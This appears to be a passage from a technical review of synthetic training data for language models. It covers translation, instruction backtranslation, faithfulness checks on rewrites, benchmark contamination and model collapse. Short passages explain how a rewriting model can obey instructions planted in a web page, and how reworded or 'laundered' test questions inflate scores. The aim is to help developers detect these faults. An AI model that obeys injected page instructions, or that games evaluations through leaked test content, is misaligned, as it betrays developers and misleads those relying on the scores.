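This approach is less useful for languages that GPT-4o hardly knows. *TopXGen* (2025), which describes generating parallel text on many topics, lists as a limitation that the generating model must already understand the language fairly well. In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tried to get round this by having language models extract rules, vocabulary and example sentences from grammar books, then use them to write parallel text for fine-tuning. The largest gains, on a variant of ChrF, were 8.8 points for Kalamang (Papuan), 5.3 for Tuatschin (Romance) and 3.3 for Mandan (Siouan). The synthetic text improved on the small set of real examples in 75% of the set-ups for Kalamang and 59% for Tuatschin, so a developer who tried only one set-up could easily have seen no improvement.

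### Translating a whole corpus

Forward translation can also supply text for pretraining. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes translating 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu to make a corpus in ten languages, including Welsh and Russian. Software split each document into sentences, a model translated them one at a time, and the software joined the results. This takes little compute, but the model translates each sentence without the previous one as context. German, for example, has three words for "it", and the right one depends on a noun that may be in the previous sentence.

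Even good translations differ from text that people wrote in the language. Linguists call the difference translationese. Translated text tends to be simpler, more explicit and more conventional, and it keeps traces of the source language's grammar. Researchers measure it in several ways. One is to count how varied the vocabulary is:

type-token ratio = number of different words / total number of words

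One can also train a classifier to tell translations from original text. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) cites earlier work in which simple classifiers did this reliably and could also identify the source language.

Kunz then measured how training on translated text affects small models, using web pages from 24 languages that Gemma 3 27B had translated into English. The translations had type-token ratios between 2.0% and 3.6%, compared with 4.8% for ordinary English web text. Kunz trained one model on each language's translations and another on ordinary English. With a gigabyte of training text, every model trained on translations was worse at predicting real English than the model trained on ordinary English. On news articles, the model trained on ordinary English had a perplexity of 11.8, and the best model trained on translations had 13.3. When choosing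 the grammatical sentence from a pair, the model trained on ordinary English was right about 75% of the time, and the models trained on a full gigabyte of translations were right between 69% and 74% of the time.

Models trained on text translated into English had better grammar when the source language's grammar was more like that of English. Models trained on better translations predicted English text better, but translation quality had no clear relation to grammar scores. Translating with a stronger external model may therefore not remove all of the effect. The web pages also covered different subjects in each language, which probably explains some of the gap. Models translate into English better than into most languages, so a corpus translated from English into Welsh could suffer more. All of Kunz's models were tiny, and larger ones may be less affected.

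Translation doesn't change what a text is about. In Kunz's samples, text translated from Telugu mentioned people by name almost twice as often as ordinary English text. Models trained on translations from nearby languages predicted the Telugu translations better, possibly because their training data contained some of the same names. A Welsh corpus translated from FineWeb-Edu would likewise cover the people, places and school subjects of the English-speaking web, and very little about Wales. A translation model might also leave place names in English, writing "Swansea" where a Welsh writer would use "Abertawe".

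Translation also easily loses dialect. A German translation of the museum's sentence about the "auld boats" would most likely be in standard German, with no sign that the original was in Scots. Deas and colleagues' study of African American Language showed that FineWeb-Edu contains very little dialect to begin with.

### Web text that is already machine-translated

Back-translation works because a person wrote the output, but a developer who collects text from the web can't be sure of that. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) collected 6.4 billion web sentences in 90 languages, each with a match in at least one other language. Of these sentences, 57.1% had matches in at least two other languages. A translated sentence appeared in 4.0 languages on average for the ten languages with the most text, and in 8.6 for the ten with the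 least.

Judging by their quality, most sentences that appeared in many languages were translated by machine. An automatic measure of quality gave an average score of 74.5 to translations found in only two languages and 68.3 to those found in eight or more. Opinion and conversation also made up 22.5% of the English sentences found in two languages but 40.1% of those found in eight or more. Many of these came from shallow English articles on topics such as deciding to be happy. Thompson and colleagues think someone translated the articles in bulk to earn advertising money.

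The 57.1% is a share of translated sentences, not of the whole web. Thompson and colleagues infer that machine translation makes up a large part of the web text in smaller languages, but they couldn't calculate the share for the 36 languages with the least data. They also tested translation quality only between major languages. Their web pages date from 2017 to 2020, before ChatGPT, so today's proportions could be quite different.

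Web text may be machine-translated, so developers have reason to check it before treating it as human-written. They can discard sentences that appear in many languages, or remove pages made with common translation plug-ins. The makers of one web corpus told Thompson and colleagues that removing such pages eliminated most of their translated pairs in smaller languages.

### Writing instructions for existing text

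The web has many texts that would make good answers for training a chatbot. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, set out to supply the missing instructions. They used Meta's LLaMA for every step rather than a commercial model:

1. They took 3,200 instructions with answers, all written by people, and fine-tuned LLaMA to predict the instruction from the answer.
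2. They extracted 502,133 passages from web pages, each the text under a heading, and had this model write an instruction for every one.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of LLaMA on the same 3,200 examples in the normal direction, then asked it to rate each new pair out of 5.
4. They fine-tuned LLaMA again on the human examples and the best new pairs. The improved model rated all the pairs again, and they used its choices to train the final model.

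Only 41,821 pairs passed the strictest selection. Most of the method's value depended on that step, because adding more unselected pairs to the training data brought no improvement. The 65-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. The best other model of that size trained without another model's output won 71.8%. Vicuna, which is half the size and was trained on ChatGPT conversations, won 89.0%. Training on human-written answers was a good substitute for copying a commercial model, but it didn't do better on this test.

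A commercial model can write the instructions instead. Köksal, Schick and colleagues (2023), in *LongForm*, gave text-davinci-003 10,000 web documents and 5,000 Wikipedia extracts. The prompt, in paraphrase, was:

Here is an output. What kind of instruction could it be the answer to?

Three versions of the prompt produced formal instructions, chatty requests and search queries, and some of these also had a desired length added. A LLaMA model fine-tuned on these examples and some from other sources scored 19.7 on writing recipes, stories and long answers, compared with 14.6 for the same model trained on Alpaca's data. The score measures overlap with text that people wrote, so it favours a model trained to write like people. It doesn't measure whether users would prefer the answers.

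### Rewriting the answer as well

Web pages don't read like a chatbot's answers, and many contain irrelevant material. Nguyen, Li and colleagues therefore added a rewriting step in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024), published the year before REWIRE. After generating an instruction for a web text, they had Llama 2 70B Chat improve the text as an answer to that instruction. They fine-tuned the base Llama 2 70B model on 51,200 examples of each kind and had GPT-4 compare the resulting models' answers with those of text-davinci-003.

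| Fine-tuning data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Selected pairs, original web text | 87.4% |
| Unselected pairs, rewritten answers | 90.5% |
| Selected pairs, rewritten answers | 91.7% |

Rewriting helped more than selection, but it gives up the main advantage of back-translation, because the successor model now learns to produce text written by a model. Nguyen and colleagues measured how similar the text was to answers that Llama wrote from the instruction alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the web text scored 0.03 and the rewritten text 0.34. The rewritten answers still kept something useful from the web, since training on 25,600 of them gave a win rate of 90.2%, compared with 87.6% for the same number of Llama's unaided answers. Some of the benefit of rewriting may come from style, because GPT-4 was the judge and may prefer answers that sound like a chatbot.

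### Catching instructions that the text doesn't answer

A generated instruction can be on the right subject and still not fit its text. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the text advertises sports coaching for people with disabilities. The instruction is written as if by the owner of the business, asking what to put in a leaflet for parents. The text could go in such a leaflet, but it doesn't give the advice requested.

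*LongForm*'s opening example has a subtler fault, which is that the instruction is much broader than the text. The instruction asks how World Cup qualification works, but the text covers only the second round of African qualifying for the 2006 tournament. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to answer broad questions too narrowly. Köksal and colleagues had people check 100 instructions, and they judged 97 relevant, but they would probably judge this one relevant too. The researchers did notice the opposite mismatch, in which a detailed news story answers a simple question and the model learns to ramble.

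Asking a model to score each pair catches some of these faults, but a weak scorer misses many. A member of Li and colleagues' team labelled 250 pairs by hand and judged 50 of them good. The improved LLaMA model found 22 of the good pairs and accepted about 20 bad ones, while GPT-4 found 46 and accepted about 6. Small models trained on 100 examples from each selection had win rates of 37.7% for LLaMA's and 41.0% for GPT-4's, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-4's selection was still much cleaner, so a developer who can afford a strong scorer has good reason to use one.

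A developer can run a round-trip check on translations, in which a model translates the text back into the original language and software compares the result with the original. This would catch a missing 1911. It would also catch a fault in de Gibert and colleagues' data, where GPT-4o sometimes wrote a sentence about its training data ending in October 2023 instead of translating the parliamentary speech. About 9,000 of these sentences were in Georgian, so a filter that checked only the language would let them through. The researchers removed them by deleting every line that contained "2023".

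Translating a text into another language and back can hide errors that the second translation reverses. If a model mistranslates "customs house" into German as "Haus der Bräuche" (a house of traditions), the phrase could come back as "house of customs", which shares both main words with the original. The method of comparison can also be biased. Thompson and colleagues found that LASER, a common tool for matching sentences across languages, scored machine translations as closer to the original than human translations. A developer who kept only the closest matches would tend to discard the human translations.

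For instructions, the equivalent of translating back is having a model answer the instruction. But a model given only "Who founded the harbour museum?" has no information about the herring merchants, so a wrong answer wouldn't mean the pair is bad. It is better to give the model the text as well and ask whether the text answers the whole instruction. If it doesn't, the developer can often fix the instruction and keep the human text. In the World Cup example, the instruction only needs to be narrowed to a request for an explanation of the second round in Africa.

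## Checking the output against its source

A developer checks a generated instruction mainly by asking whether the text answers it. A rewritten page can have more kinds of errors, and most of them can't be found by reading the rewrite alone, because a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. A person or a program has to compare the rewrite with the original.

### Eight faults to look for

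The table shows how each fault could appear in a rewrite of the invented museum page. The page names herring merchants as the founders, dates the museum to 1911, gives the opening hours and ends with a sentence in Scots about tarring boats. The last two rows use a version of the page with one more line.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Omission | The rewrite leaves out the opening hours. |
| Addition | "Fishermen tarred their boats before 1 May." |
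| Contradiction | "The museum is closed on Sundays." |
| Altered number or name | "The Herring family founded the museum in 1919." |
| Summary instead of a rewrite | "This page gives visitor information about a museum." |
| Refusal or chat phrase | "Sure! Here is a paraphrased version:" |
| Obeying the page | A line for children reads "Write a letter from a herring merchant to a friend", and the model writes the letter. |
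| Softening | The page adds that the founders inherited money from selling fish to slave plantations. The rewrite mentions only "overseas trade". |

*REPRO* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) includes eight rewrites of one short web page, a list of five facts about the Gallipoli campaign of the First World War. REWIRE's version added the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, several battles and Winston Churchill's resignation, none of which the page mentions. A rewriter trained only to produce high-quality text dated the start of the campaign to 19 May 1915. The page gives no day, and the landings began on 25 April. Another rewriter, trained to score well with DCLM's quality classifier, adopted an academic tone and described the page instead of rewriting it. Its version mentioned "a detailed account of the casualties" but left out all the casualty figures.

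Some of the samples that Niklaus and colleagues published from FinePhrase have similar faults. One sample that should be a table contains only a few sentences about a table. Two others list Ellen DeGeneres among the clients of the architect Paul Revere Williams, who died in January 1980, when DeGeneres was 21. The source article probably named her as a later owner of a house he designed.

A model may follow instructions that appear in a page because it receives the developer's prompt and the page as one continuous text. Exercises and exam questions can cause this by accident, and a website's owner could plant an instruction on purpose. Marking where the page begins and ends, and telling the model to treat everything in between as text to rewrite, helps but doesn't always work. Softening, where the model tones down or drops sensitive material, is harder to notice in a single document. A developer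 can count how many pages mention slavery or suicide, for example, before and after rewriting. If the number falls sharply, they can read some of the pages that lost the mention.

### Checks on names, numbers and wording

Ordinary software can catch the most obvious failures. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), on web text for training medical models, describes two filters for rewritten documents. The first drops a document if a language detector gives less than 50% confidence that it is in the right language. The second drops documents with abnormal repetition or too many symbols. Neither filter compares the rewrite with the original, so a fluent rewrite that contains invented information passes both.

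Searching for phrases such as "Here is a" finds chat remarks left in the rewrite, and comparing the lengths of the two texts finds many rewrites that are only summaries. Software can also list the names and numbers in both texts and flag any that appear only in the rewrite. On the museum page, this would catch the wrong date of 1919, but it would also wrongly flag a change from "the first o May" to "1 May". It would miss a rewrite of the Gallipoli page that swapped the numbers of British and French dead, because every number and nationality in the rewrite would also appear in the source.

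### Checks on meaning

BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A small language model turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. For every token in one text, software then finds the most similar token in the other:

R = average best match for the original's tokens in the rewrite

P = average best match for the rewrite's tokens in the original

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

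BERTScore falls when a rewrite goes off topic, but it can stay high when a fact is wrong. "Open" and "closed" appear in similar contexts and so get similar numbers, and one wrong digit barely changes an average over hundreds of tokens. Good cleaning also lowers the score. Seven of the museum page's ten lines are menu items or advertising, and once the rewriter removes them, their tokens have no good match in the output.

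In an entailment test, a model decides whether one text supports a particular sentence. *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment* (2025), which concerns documents that models write for search systems, defines a faithfulness score this way:

faithfulness = supported sentences / all sentences in the generated text

If a rewrite of the museum page has three sentences, on the founding, the opening hours and the fishermen, and the original supports only the first two, the rewrite scores 67%. A rewrite with only the founding sentence would score 100%, even though it leaves out everything else. The same paper also scores existing documents from the collection, which gives a realistic standard for the generated ones.

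Key-point recall works in the other direction. A model lists the important points in the original and marks each one as supported, omitted or contradicted in the rewrite. The rewrite with the fishermen could score 100%, because it keeps every point on the page, while the one-sentence version would score badly. A developer who wants to catch both additions and omissions needs both tests. Neither would detect that the Scots had gone, and key-point recall also depends on which points the model lists as important. If the list leaves out the opening hours, the test won't show that the rewrite dropped them.

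### RePro's four rewards

Yu and Xiong used such checks to train the rewriter itself. Their method, RePro (ICML 2026), starts with a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B. They prompted the model to delete menus and advertising, keep everything meaningful and add nothing. The model wrote eight versions of each of 41,000 training pages, and training made it more likely to write like the versions that scored above their average.

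Four rewards made up the score. In these formulas, x is the original and x′ is the rewrite:

```
quality   = DataMan(x′) − DataMan(x)
meaning   = 1 if BERTScore(x, x′) ≥ 0.65, otherwise 0
structure = 1 if x′ keeps the format of x, otherwise 0
length    = 1 if x′ is at most 1.25 times as long as x, otherwise 0

total = 3 × quality + meaning + structure + length
```

DataMan is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that grades text out of 5. For the structure reward, Qwen3-4B judged whether the rewrite kept the source's formatting, such as a bulleted list.

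These rewards don't fully rule out unfaithful text. A version that gains two quality points but fails all three faithfulness tests scores 6, the same as one that gains one point and passes all three. The length reward sets no minimum length, so a short summary passes. Yu and Xiong chose the BERTScore threshold of 0.65 because about two-thirds of ordinary prompted rewrites reached it, but they didn't test whether rewrites above it were accurate.

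RePro's training kept the rewriter closer to its sources. Across 30,000 documents, its rewrites had an average BERTScore of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the untrained model with the same prompt. When the model was trained without the BERTScore reward, the average was 0.56. The share of documents with DataMan's top grade was 20% for the originals, 25% for the untrained model's rewrites, and 60% for RePro's.

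In the key-point test, RePro's rewrites preserved 95% of the points in the originals and omitted up to 92% fewer points than WRAP's and REWIRE's rewrites did. REWIRE prompts the model to improve the text rather than reproduce it faithfully, so a large difference is unsurprising. The test measures only how much of the original survives, so it doesn't count REWIRE's additions, such as the archduke.

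RePro's version of the Gallipoli page has subtler faults. The page gives 43,000 British deaths, but the rewrite changes this to 43,000 British casualties, a term that usually includes the wounded. It also adds that the Allies withdrew "despite initial advances", which isn't on the page. Yu and Xiong nevertheless present this as an example of strict adherence to the original. In another of their examples, someone answers a programming question with "i THINK" and a short explanation. The rewrite turns this into a confident worked solution, and the page rises from the bottom 5% of a quality ranking to the top 3%. The answer happened to be right, but a rewriter that removes doubt would also make a wrong answer sound confident.

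### Whether faithfulness helps the successor model

Yu and Xiong then trained successor models with 400 million parameters on good original pages, alone or with an equal amount of rewritten text. The table gives average scores on 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original pages only | 18.99 |
| With rewrites from a model trained on GPT-4o examples | 19.22 |
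| With rewrites from a model trained for quality only | 19.46 |
| With WRAP rewrites | 19.54 |
| With rewrites from the untrained model | 19.85 |
| With REWIRE rewrites | 20.13 |
| With rewrites from a model trained on GPT-4o examples, then with all four rewards | 20.82 |
| With RePro rewrites (all four rewards) | 21.66 |

Leaving out the three faithfulness rewards lowered the score by 2.2 points. The gap is probably not due to chance, since three runs on different samples of original pages differed by less than 0.1 points, although Yu and Xiong didn't repeat the rewriting runs. But the gap doesn't prove that false statements harmed the successor model, because the three rewards also preserve the original's format and length. The rewriter trained only for quality turned a short list into a long essay, and a loss of variety in form could explain part of the gap.

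A later method, SynPro, gave a similar result. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained a model to rephrase pages and turn them into other forms, such as questions with answers. Removing the faithfulness rewards lowered the successor model's average accuracy on nine tests from 50.3% to 48.5%.

REWIRE's released text came from different pages and a much larger rewriter, so Yu and Xiong also tried its prompt with Qwen3-4B on their own pages, which scored 19.87. With a larger successor model (1.4 billion parameters), RePro's lead over the released REWIRE text shrank to 0.9 points, and REWIRE did slightly better on tests of world knowledge, as one would expect if its large rewriter was adding facts learned in its own training.

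Yu and Xiong had GPT-4o rewrite 50,000 pages and trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the results, without the rewards. The successor model scored lower with this model's rewrites than with the original Qwen3-4B's. Training on the examples first and then with the rewards also gave a lower average than the rewards alone, although it gave the best score on world knowledge. Yu and Xiong suspect that the examples contained some of GPT-4o's own knowledge, which helped on factual tests and hurt elsewhere. Because they tested a small model's imitation of GPT-4o, the result is weak evidence of how useful GPT-4o's own rewrites would be.

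RePro also uses much less compute than REWIRE. According to the conference summary of *RePro*, a version with 1 billion parameters is roughly 87 times faster than REWIRE. Yu and Xiong put the compute for rewriting 72 billion tokens at 727 hours on an H100 chip, including training, compared with 63,360 hours for REWIRE. The small version's text gave a score of 21.75, about the same as the 4-billion-parameter version's.

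### Faithfulness graded by other models

Almost all of this evidence, apart from the successor models' test scores, comes from other models. Models graded RePro's rewrites on quality, similarity to the originals, structure and key points. Yu and Xiong say they looked through many examples by hand, but report no error rate from human readers.

In the SynPro experiments, a judge model checked a 1-billion-parameter model's reformatted versions of 1,000 documents. It rated 34.8% of them as faithful before the model was trained with all the rewards, and 96.1% afterward. The judge was a small Qwen model trained on 10,000 labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and it was right on 95% of the cases used to validate it. The same judge had supplied the faithfulness reward, so the rewriter had been trained partly to score well on this test. A judge that is wrong about one time in twenty also can't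 reliably distinguish a rewriter that is 96% faithful from one that is 92% or 100% faithful.

Yu and Xiong ran an independent check, using separate software to compare the names in each output with those in the original. The trained model kept more than 80% of the original's names in 76% of its outputs, and the untrained model did so in 62%. Training therefore seems to have improved faithfulness, but this gap is much smaller than the one between 34.8% and 96.1%. The low figure for the untrained model suggests that making questions and answers with a small rewriter and no checks is risky.

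### Reading a random sample

People can catch faults that these measures miss, such as lost dialect or a softened account of slavery. They can't read 10 million rewrites, but a random sample gives a usable estimate. Suppose that readers compare 1,000 rewrites with their originals and find contradictions in 20. The observed rate, p, is 2%. The Wilson formula gives a range for the true rate, where n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

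(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If reviewers read 1,000 rewritten documents and find that 20 contradict their source, the 95% confidence interval for the contradiction rate is about 1.3% to 3.1%. In a corpus of 10 million documents, that means between 130,000 and 307,000 with a contradiction. Finding 80 such documents in a sample of 4,000 would narrow the interval to about 1.6% to 2.5%. At three minutes per document, the first sample takes 50 hours to read and the second takes 200.

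Finding no contradictions in a sample of 300 rewrites doesn't rule out an error rate of about 1%, which would mean 100,000 faulty documents in 10 million. If 1% of all rewrites had a contradiction, a sample of 300 would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing none.

These ranges account only for sampling error. They assume that readers notice every contradiction, so it is worth having two people read some of the same documents independently. A random sample also provides little information about rare material. If one page in 500 contains dialect, a sample of 1,000 will include about two such pages, so the developer should draw a separate sample of those.

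A judge model can extend the readers' work if they first measure its mistakes. The correction is:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge model catches 80% of contradictions, wrongly flags 3% of good rewrites and flags 5% of the corpus overall. The true rate of contradictions is then (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 2.6%. Only about two in five of the flagged documents would contain a contradiction. Deleting everything flagged would remove more good rewrites than bad ones, which may be acceptable when text is plentiful. Another option is to send the flagged documents to a stronger model.

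### Test questions in new words

A perfectly faithful rewrite can still spoil the evaluation of the successor model. Some web pages contain questions from well-known tests, often with the answers, and a model that has trained on them may score well because it remembers them. Developers usually search the training text for long runs of words from the tests. Suppose that a test contained the museum's founding sentence:

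Herring merchants founded the museum in 1911 in the old customs house.

A rewriter might turn it into this:

The old customs house became a museum in 1911, when herring merchants set it up.

The longest run of words the two sentences share is "the old customs house", so a search for shared ten-word runs would find nothing. But a model trained on the second sentence could answer any question about the first.

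In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on reworded test questions, and it scored about as well as GPT-4 on those tests. Word-matching searches failed to detect the reworded questions. They proposed a two-step check in which software finds the training texts closest in meaning to each test question, and a strong language model then judges whether any of them is the same question in different words. In two widely used training corpora, this check found overlaps with 8% to 18% of HumanEval, a programming test. The check costs more to run than word matching, and the model's errors affect the count.

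Even that check can't find a leak that comes through the external model. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, trained one model on test questions, then used it to teach a very small model with other, legitimate questions. The small model never trained on the test questions, yet it scored up to 75% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science on which guessing scores 25%. It learned from the first model's numerical scores for each possible answer. These carry more information than ordinary text, so rewritten web pages probably leak less. The best protection is to also test on questions written after the external model finished training.

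Niklaus and colleagues used word matching to check FinePhrase for leaked test questions. Even for the worst combination of prompt and rewriter, they flagged only 5,991 of 10.5 million documents (0.057%). The rewritten text had slightly fewer matches than the source pages, but this doesn't show that rewriting reduced leakage, because rewording would lower the count even if every test question survived in other words.

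The audit is more useful for comparing rewriters. SmolLM2's text had 651 flagged documents per billion tokens, fewer than text from four of the other five model families, and still gave the best test scores. Word-for-word copying therefore doesn't explain its success, although reworded questions might.

### A record for every document

Developers discover some faults only after a rewriter has processed the whole corpus. They then need to find every document that the same model and prompt produced. A provenance record, a short note kept with each document, makes this possible. The table shows what this record could contain for the museum page.

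| Field | Example entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Page address, crawl date and archive file | Finding the page and its owner |
| Original text | Stored copy, with a checksum that reveals any later change | Comparing it with the rewrite |
| Passage | Lines 8 to 10 | Matching a rewrite to the right part of a long page |
| Operation | Rewritten in Wikipedia style | Separating it from original and translated text |
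| Model | Gemma 3 1B, with the exact version | Removing or replacing one model's output |
| Prompt and settings | Prompt version 4, temperature 0.5, top-p 0.9 | Repeating the work or tracing a fault |
| Date | 12 November 2026 | Knowing which terms of use applied |
| Rights | The page's licence and the model's terms | Deciding who may use the text, and for what |
| Faithfulness checks | Two of three sentences supported, with the judge's version; no human reader | Checking again when a better judge appears |
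| Test search | Names of the tests, method and date | Knowing which leaks the search could have missed |

Niklaus and colleagues name the crawl archive file for the FinePhrase samples in their paper. One such file holds thousands of pages, so a useful record also needs the page's URL. Prompts can be long, but the developer can store each version once and put only the version number in the record.

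When one model translates a document and another rewrites it, each step needs its own record. If the developer later finds that the translation model left out dates, they can redo both steps from the original instead of using the rewriting model to repair a translation that lacks them.

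## Mixing rewritten and original text, and the risk of model collapse

Most projects train on both the original pages and the rewrites, so they have to choose a mixing ratio, the share of synthetic text in the final training set. If the share is too high, the successor model may lose rare words, facts and styles that the external model failed to reproduce. When each generation of models trains on the previous one's output, these losses can build up until the text no longer resembles the original, a process researchers call model collapse.

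### Why rare words disappear first

Suppose that one word in a million in a corpus is "customs-house", and that a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If it writes a million words, "customs-house" should appear once on average, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

Suppose a word doesn't appear in a sample of one model's output. If the next model learns only from that sample and never produces a word it hasn't seen, no later model in the chain can recover the missing word, even though the first model made no mistake.

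Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) worked out how fast this happens in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. If a word appears λ times in the original text and every later sample is the same size, their formula for the chance that it is missing after k rounds is

e^(−λ × g_k), where g_1 = 1 and g_(k+1) = 1 − e^(−g_k)

| Appearances in the original text | Missing after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
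|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | almost never | almost never | 14% |

Words that appear only once or twice are therefore at risk of being lost immediately, long before common words are. Real language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so a lost word could come back. But developers often set a low temperature or a top-p limit, which removes unlikely words faster than chance alone would.

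The second calculation is about variety. Suppose that sentence lengths in a corpus follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A model estimates the curve from n sentences, writes n new ones, and the next model estimates the curve from those. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, which measures the spread, is slightly too small on average, because it measures each sentence's distance from the sample's own mean and not from the true one. The share of the variance left after k rounds is, on average,

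(1 − 1/n)^k

With 100 sentences and 100 rounds, the average variance falls to 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its original value. A standard correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, keeps the average variance constant but doesn't prevent the collapse. A few chains develop a very large variance, which keeps the average from falling, while the variance of a typical chain still drops to a little over a third of its original value. The loss is extremely slow when n is large, and a corpus contains billions of sentences, so the disappearance of rare items is the more pressing problem for real training data.

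Both calculations describe models that write from scratch. A rewriting model has the source page in its prompt and can copy "customs-house" even if the word is rare, so the 37% figure doesn't apply to it directly. It may still replace the word with a more common one.

### Replacing the original data or adding to it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment, published in *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, when a model loses rare material, from late collapse, when its output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data. They attribute collapse mainly to limited samples, but a model may also be too simple to represent the data, or its training procedure may fit the data imperfectly. These errors compound over generations of models.

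"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" reports an experiment with OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. The model was first fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34 (lower is better). The training articles were then split into blocks of 64 tokens. The model wrote the next 64 tokens after each block, and the next generation of the model was fine-tuned on that output. When later generations trained on no original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

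In one published sample, the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The experiment used beam search, which favours the most likely wording, so the output probably lost variety faster than it would have with random sampling. The researchers also penalised repeated phrases to test whether repetition explained the result, but this made the results worse and doubled the perplexity.

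Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new set of the same size. In some runs they replaced the old stories with the new ones, and in others they kept both. Error on test stories rose each round when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated. The accumulated sets were also larger, so the researchers tried replacing the old stories with synthetic sets that grew each round. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so size alone doesn't explain the benefit of keeping the originals.

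They also proved a version of the result for linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of d input numbers to each of T examples. If σ² is the variance of the random noise in the examples, the error of the first model is

E = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

When each round's data replaces the last, the error after n rounds is n × E. When the data accumulates, it is

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds E × π²/6, or about 1.64 × E

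When each round's synthetic data is added to the earlier data, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the total, so its noise adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error as it would if the batch replaced the earlier data. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the original if the data is replaced and 1.63 times if it accumulates. If each round trains on a larger but purely synthetic set, the error grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, slowly but without limit.

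The regression model's error is bounded, but it can still be up to 64% higher than with the original data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulating a lot of synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of faces, error rose slowly even with accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

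### Harm from small synthetic shares

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) considered a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. They too used linear regression, and asked what happens as the total amount of data grows while the synthetic share stays fixed. When there are many more examples than inputs, the error is roughly

σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of examples, p is the share that is synthetic, and c² measures how far the synthetic data departs from the real data. Adding data shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second, so the error levels off at p²c². The paper's most quoted conclusion is that even 1% synthetic data can cause this plateau.

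The size of the floor depends on the synthetic share and on how close the synthetic data is to the real data. If σ² and c² are both 1, a synthetic share of 1% puts the floor at 0.0001. With 100 examples per input, the ordinary error is 0.01, a hundred times larger, so the effect of the synthetic data would go unnoticed. The ordinary error falls to the level of the floor only at 10,000 examples per input. At a synthetic share of one third, the floor is about 0.11, which equals the ordinary error at just nine examples per input. If the synthetic data is much closer to the real data, with c² at 0.01, that floor drops to about 0.001.

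Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of children's stories and imitations written by another GPT-2 model. Moderate amounts of imitation slowed the improvement that normally comes with more data. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but it didn't stop in this experiment. Larger language models had written the "original" stories both here and in the TinyStories experiment, so neither tested how much of the variety of human writing would survive.

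These results conflict less than their titles suggest. Shumailov and colleagues discarded most or all of the original data in each round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept it and asked whether error would grow without limit over many rounds. Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether error in a single round would keep falling towards zero as the corpus grew. The last two results are compatible because a model's error can stay within a limit and still be higher than it needed to be.

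All three groups also assume that the original data is the standard, so any departure from it counts as damage. That assumption fits their experiments but not data cleaning, because raw web text contains menus and spam that users don't want a chatbot to reproduce. A rewrite can be closer to what users want than its source was. The external model has also learned from far more text than the page it is rewriting, so it may supply correct information that the page lacks.

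*Position* (2025), a review of the different meanings of model collapse, concludes that catastrophic failure is unlikely if developers train on accumulating synthetic data alongside real data. It leaves open how much rare content future models will lose, and notes that such losses often harm particular groups of people. This loss seems the right risk to worry about. The evidence gives little reason to expect a well-run project to produce a model that writes nonsense, but a model could lose its knowledge of Scots or the names of small museums without any visible drop in its average score.

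### One round of training at scale

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest controlled test of mixing ratios in this literature, reported in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens each, at a cost of more than 100,000 hours of chip time. The original text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without quality filtering. Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, produced three kinds of synthetic text:

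- Wikipedia-style rewrites of web pages.
- Question-and-answer versions of web pages.
- Textbooks. The model wrote an outline from a web page, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone, so most of the content was its own.

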